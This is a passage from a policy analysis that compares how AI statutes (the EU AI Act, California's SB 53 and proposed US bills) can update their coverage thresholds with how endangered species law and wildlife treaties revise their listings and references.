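The bill guards against some accounting tricks. Spending counts whether a company records it as a yearly expense or spreads it over several years, and affiliates' figures count too. But the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. A court would probably read it more broadly, since Congress would have no reason to exempt the simplest corporate structure, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "directly". The bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below $1 billion could move up a tier by testing its models more thoroughly.

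Two newer proposals would give the government a larger role. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Those two categories differ once a model like Osprey falls behind the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer also describes a revised FRONTIER Act, so the July figures may not be final.

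These duties need different definitions. Approval before release can depend on a capability test, because the model exists by then. Monitoring during training needs a threshold based on compute or company size, because evaluators have to know which company to visit before anyone can test the model.

The FRONTIER Act's July text leaves a gap because a developer counts as large only if it meets both a spending condition and a revenue condition. A laboratory might spend $3 billion in two years, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and use it only for its own research. With no revenue, it would not be a large developer however much it spent. It would have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could restrict its model in an emergency. But unlike large developers, it would not need a risk framework or an audit, or have to report catastrophic risks from internal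 use. SB 53 would also exempt it from the heavier duties. The June draft would not cover it at all, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would. Removing the revenue condition from the "large" tier would close the gap and add few companies, since not many can spend $1 billion on AI while earning less than $50 million.

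## Who may redraw a category, and how long it takes

Training compute, test scores and revenue all become outdated as ways to identify the AI developers that matter, so a law's long-run coverage depends on who may change its definitions and how fast they can act. Species law has the longest record of such changes. Under the Endangered Species Act, anyone may petition for a change. Officials must answer by deadlines that courts can enforce, but most species have waited far longer than the law allows.

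### Petitions, findings and lawsuits

Requests to protect a species go to the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, to the National Marine Fisheries Service (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *The Petition Process*, 2025). People can also ask for a species to be taken off the list, as industry groups and nonprofits did for the gray wolf in August 2026, according to Cheuk's *Property rights group petitions FWS to strip protections for gray wolves* (2026). The statute sets the time limits (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Section 4. Determination of Endangered Species and Threatened Species*).

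| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| First finding: does the petition show that the change may be warranted? | 90 days, where practicable |
| Second finding, after a full review of the species | 12 months from receiving the petition |
| Final rule | One year from the proposed rule, plus up to six months if there is substantial disagreement about the data |
| Emergency rule | Can take effect at once, but lapses after 240 days unless officials complete the normal procedure |
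| Review of every listed species | At least once every five years |

The 90-day finding only screens out weak petitions. For the 12-month finding, officials consider five kinds of threat: loss of habitat, overuse, disease or predation, inadequate regulation, and any other natural or human cause. They must base their decision "solely" on the best scientific and commercial data available. They may weigh economic costs when choosing a species' critical habitat, but not when deciding whether to list the species.

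The 12-month finding can have three results. If officials find that listing is not warranted, the petition fails, though the petitioner can go to court. If they find that it is warranted, they publish a proposed rule. They can also find that listing is "warranted but precluded", meaning the species qualifies but work on other species has to come first. In that case, they must show that they are making progress on those other species and reconsider the petition every year.

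A species in this third group becomes a "candidate", and the Fish and Wildlife Service notes that candidates have no protection under the Act. There is also no limit on how long a species can remain a candidate, according to *Environmental Litigation* (2017), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. But the government at least has to admit in public that it is leaving a qualifying species unprotected.

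Congress added most of these deadlines in 1982, along with a right for anyone to sue when officials miss them. The GAO counted 141 such lawsuits between fiscal years 2005 and 2015, involving 1,441 species. Most ended in a settlement, since nobody disputed that the government was late. The settlements set new deadlines but did not dictate what officials decided.

The lawsuits affected which species officials considered first. The Fish and Wildlife Service told the GAO that it had put off other work to meet the deadlines in its settlements. Critics object that this lets litigants set the agency's priorities. Environmental groups answer that some species would still be waiting if nobody had sued. Both claims can be true, because the Service had more work than it could fund. Two petitions in 2007 asked it to protect 674 species, and another in 2010 named 404, while Congress capped its spending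 on listing.

### How long species wait

*Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing* (Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald, 2016) covers 1,338 species that gained protection under the US Endangered Species Act between 1973 and 2014. Their median wait for listing was 12.1 years, about six times the two years that the law allows after an outside petition. Plants and invertebrates waited longer than vertebrates.

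A later study, *Too few, too late* (Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson, 2022), found shorter waits between petition and protection. The median wait was 5.9 years for species petitioned from 1992 to 1999, 9.1 years for those from 2000 to 2009, and 3.0 years for those from 2010 to 2020.

The last figure does not show that the process has become faster. It covers only 26 species and leaves out any that had not gained protection by 2020, such as one petitioned for in 2012 that was still waiting eight years later. The 12.1-year median also leaves out species that are still waiting, but it is less distorted because it covers four decades.

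The 2010 petition shows how much these medians can understate the wait. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 15 years the government had protected 51 of the petition's 404 species and had still not decided on 159. The median wait among those 210 species is therefore more than 15 years. Greenwald and his colleagues work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which filed the petition and often sues the government, but the count is easy to check against official notices.

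Some of that time was useful. The Center withdrew its request for 139 species after biologists reclassified them, found more populations or concluded that the threats had shrunk. If officials had met the deadline, they might have listed some of these species by mistake. But waiting is dangerous for a species that really is in trouble, and Eberhard and colleagues found that most species still gain protection only when very few individuals are left.

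Listing has almost stopped under the second Trump administration. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Protects Fewest Species Ever Under Endangered Species Act* (2026), officials protected three species in nearly two years, all after court orders, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973. On 30 November 2026 the government proposed to list six more, in response to petitions from 2007 to 2012 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Six Imperiled Species Proposed for Endangered Species Act Protections*, 2026). Five of the six would be listed as "threatened", a status that has brought no automatic protection since July, so officials would also have to write protective rules for them.

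### How Congress removed the wolves

Congress can change the list much faster. In April 2009 the Fish and Wildlife Service took most of the gray wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains off the list but kept those in Wyoming on it. A federal court struck down the rule in August 2010. The same court later explained in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Salazar* that the Service had broken the Act by protecting a listed species in only part of its range. The Service had treated the wolves on both sides of the Wyoming border as one distinct population segment, so it had to list all of them or none.

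Congress answered with one section of a budget law, which President Obama signed on 15 April 2011. The section required the government to reissue the 2009 rule within 60 days, "without regard to any other provision of statute or regulation", and barred courts from reviewing the result. *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Reissuance of Final Rule* (2011), the Service's notice, removed the wolves in Montana, Idaho and parts of Oregon, Washington and Utah from the list on 5 May, 20 days after the signing. An appeals court upheld the provision because Congress had amended the Endangered Species Act as it applied to these wolves, according to the case summary on animallaw.info.

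Congress overruled the court's reading of the Act, which a legislature is entitled to do. The Service had already wanted to remove these wolves from the list. But Congress could have used the same procedure to remove an animal on the edge of extinction, because it, unlike the Service, does not have to produce any evidence.

Opponents of the wolf's remaining protection tried to end it in several ways in 2026. A bill to delist the wolf passed the House but stalled in the Senate (Dorenkamp, *Bill to delist gray wolf sits in Senate committee*, 2026), where Cory Booker, a Democrat, blocked an attempt to pass it on 4 August (Stevenson, *Senate Dem blocks Republican bill to delist gray wolf*, 2026). Industry groups submitted their petition later that month. By late September, an executive order had also called for delisting, according to Learn's *Wolves* (2026). Only the bill could have changed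 the list without an agency first reviewing the science.

### Separating names from their legal effects

Wildlife treaties face a different kind of revision, in which scientists rename a species that the law already protects or split it into several. CITES, the treaty on wildlife trade, therefore adopts particular books and papers as its standard references. An older version of its rules, *Resolution Conf. 12.11 (Rev. CoP16)*, explains that names in biology keep changing and that the treaty works less well if countries have no common reference. Scientists can publish a new classification at any time, but the member countries decide at a conference whether to adopt name changes for the treaty's purposes.

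The references can stay in use for decades. For most mammals, CITES was still using a handbook from 2005 when its members met in late 2025. For African elephants, it used the 1993 edition until a CITES specialist (2025) recommended dropping it. IISD (2025), a research institute that reports on treaty negotiations, records that the members recognised two species of African elephant at the 2025 meeting.

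If a treaty used a fixed edition of a checklist to define the antelope that lives in three valleys, a later split into three species would change nothing for traders and customs officers until the treaty's members adopted a newer edition. The members could then list all three species at the same meeting. If the treaty instead referred to "the current checklist", two of the three species could lose protection on the day taxonomists published the split, without a vote by the members.

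However, a fixed edition falls behind the science. It leaves out species that biologists have described since, and a researcher and a customs officer may use different names for the same animal. The treaty on migratory species, the CMS, uses both methods. An annex to its *Resolution 12.27 (Rev.COP14)* adopts a "continuously updated" list for marine mammals but the 2005 handbook for land mammals. A 2026 version of the resolution acknowledges that a new reference may merge or split species (CMS, *Resolution 12.27 (Rev.COP15)*, 2026).

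Until 2025, a government that wanted to update its laws on birds first had to choose among several competing world checklists. The checklists' editors then combined their work in a single list of 11,131 species, published on 11 June 2025 and described in *AviList*. They resolved more than 1,000 disagreements about which birds were separate species, and the editors of two older lists stopped making independent changes to them. AviList (2026) plans a new edition every year. Parties to a treaty can now adopt one dated edition and replace it on a regular schedule.

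AI law could handle technical references the same way. If a statute covered any model that did well on "current benchmarks", the researchers who maintain those benchmarks would change what the law covers whenever they revised one. The statute could instead name a dated version of each benchmark and require an official to decide every year whether to adopt a newer one.

### What the European Commission may change

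The EU AI Act gives the Commission several powers to revise its categories without a new law. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the compute threshold for systemic risk when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms or chips have improved. It may also add benchmarks and other indicators.

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission could probably add software that screens tenants for private landlords, since housing fits under essential services. It could not add software that ranks people on a dating app, however much harm it did, because no existing area covers dating. The Commission may also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if this does not lower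 the overall level of protection.

The Commission's powers to amend the filter in Article 6, which exempts some systems with a listed use, also favour protection. The Commission *may* loosen the conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" of listed systems that pose no significant risk, but it *must* delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection.

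The Commission makes all these changes through delegated acts. It consults experts from the member states and adopts the act, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the member states' governments) then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

The Commission can designate a single model as a systemic risk without a delegated act. The scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" giving its facts and reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but it has no duty to designate the model and no deadline for deciding.

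The Commission must also consider once a year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changing, and report its findings to the Parliament and the Council. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider whether Annex III needs new areas, which only legislators can add.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used any of these powers to change the compute threshold, Annex III or the filter, or to have designated a model below the threshold. The European Parliament and Council made the changes to the Act's categories so far, through the Digital Omnibus. That law also gave the Commission a new delegated power over overlaps with product-safety law.

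The Omnibus passed quickly for EU legislation. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. The AI Act had taken more than three years. Legislators probably moved faster on the Omnibus because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The Commission has no similar deadline for revisiting the compute threshold.

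### Recommendations in California, rules in Washington

California's legislators also expected their definitions to become outdated. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies, and must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer determine before training whether the law will apply.

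Those are sensible criteria, but the department can only advise. The 10^26 threshold stays the same until the legislature passes another statute, and the legislature does not have to respond. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the compute thresholds itself from 2027, although the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost condition. New York and Illinois have copied California's number, so if California changed it, its definition would differ from theirs until their legislatures acted.

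A federal agency can normally change a definition only by making a rule. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them, and publishes a final version that usually takes effect 30 to 60 days later. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the process takes several months to several years, and a White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months more. An agency can skip steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China.

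Since *Loper Bright*, courts have also been less willing to accept that an agency may define a term. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that courts would play a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain AI. *Legal Considerations* calls her warning somewhat overstated, since Congress can still explicitly delegate the task to agencies.

Congress would have to word such an instruction carefully. If it let an agency update only the number of operations, the agency might be unable to respond when another measure, such as the computation a model uses to answer questions, became more important. A very broad power carries legal risk because, under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance, and some judges want Congress to make all the main policy choices itself. The safest statute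 would probably list several measures the agency may use and state which dangers the definition should cover.

### Who can force a decision

The table compares species listing with the main procedures for AI.

| | Species listing | EU threshold and Annex III | EU designation of one model | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for a change | Anyone, and officials must answer | Nobody has a right to an answer | The scientific panel; the provider, if it wants the designation lifted | Outside groups can advise the department |
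| Evidence required | Best available scientific and commercial data | State of the art for the threshold; risk equal to listed uses for Annex III | Capabilities or impact equal to those of the most advanced models | Technical developments, research and standards |
| Deadline | About two years, enforceable in court | Yearly review of Annex III, but no deadline for a change | None for a first designation | Yearly report, but no deadline for legislators |
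| Things already classified | Stay listed until a new rule removes them | Depends on the amendment | Stays in the tier until the Commission lifts the designation | Depends on the new statute |

The biggest difference is in who may ask for a category to be changed. A biologist who thinks a snail is disappearing can force the US government to give reasons if it does nothing, and can challenge those reasons in court. A researcher who finds that a small model is dangerous can write to the Commission or to the scientific panel, but neither has to reply.

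EU institutions and member states can sometimes sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden did so when the Commission missed a 2013 deadline for defining which chemicals disrupt hormones, and the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in 2015. That case depended on a fixed date in the law, whereas Article 51(3) only requires the Commission to act "when necessary", which is much harder to enforce.

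A right to petition would therefore improve AI law, but experience with endangered species law suggests two safeguards. Petitioners should have to supply evidence about each model or use they name, so that they cannot overwhelm the regulator by naming hundreds at once. The regulator also needs enough staff to meet its deadlines, or lawsuits over missed deadlines will determine the order of its work.

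For AI, the rules for systems already classified matter more than one would think from reading the statutes. Suppose the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26. The hypothetical model Heron, at 3.8 × 10^25, would lose the presumption that put it in the upper tier, though people could still misuse it as before. Endangered species law is more careful about removing protection. After a species recovers and leaves the list, officials must monitor it for at least five years, and they can use an emergency rule to protect it again. The Commission could also ask providers to keep reporting serious incidents for some time after a model leaves the tier.

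The Act's exemption for older systems applies only to those sold before the high-risk rules begin, so adding a use to Annex III can impose those rules on systems already on the market. If the Commission added tenant screening in 2029, a company that had started selling tenant-screening software in 2028 would not be exempt, and the delegated act would need to give the company time to comply.

### Speed against stability

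A species may decline during a two-year review, but it remains the same kind of animal. AI models change much more in that time. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and one estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. Suppose regulators propose a threshold equal to the largest known run. If the change takes eight months, as the Omnibus did, the threshold will be about a third of the largest run when it takes effect, and developers will need only a little over half as much compute to match a given ability. If it takes two years, the legal limit for a species review, the threshold will be one twenty-fifth of the largest run, and developers will need about a sixth as much compute. A procedure as slow as the typical species listing would be too slow to keep the threshold useful.

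Still, there are good reasons not to change definitions too often. Developers reserve chips well before they start training, and they need to know which duties will apply when they finish. Every revision also gives companies another chance to lobby for a narrower category, and they can usually afford more lobbyists than the people the law protects. Repeated reversals also make planning difficult. Rocky Mountain wolves lost federal protection in 2009, regained it in 2010 and lost it again in 2011, which was hard on ranchers and state wildlife managers whether or not they supported protection.

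The case for stability is strongest for definitions that decide how a company must organise itself, such as the revenue threshold that determines whether it must write a risk framework. Little is lost if that figure is two years out of date. The case is weakest when somebody discovers that a particular model is dangerous, because within days a model that people can download may spread too widely to be recalled.

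The Endangered Species Act already treats these cases differently. An emergency rule can protect a species on the day officials publish it, but they must give detailed reasons, withdraw the rule if the evidence turns out to be poor, and complete the normal procedure within 240 days to keep the protection in place. Under the ordinary procedure, officials who withdraw a proposed listing for lack of evidence may not propose it again without new information.

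The Commission's power to designate a single model is fairly close to an emergency listing, since the provider's duties start as soon as it learns of the decision. But a designation does not expire, so the provider has to persuade the Commission to lift it. California has no equivalent, but its legislators could let an official place a model below 10^26 operations under the frontier rules for 240 days, with published reasons, while the state decided whether to change the definition.
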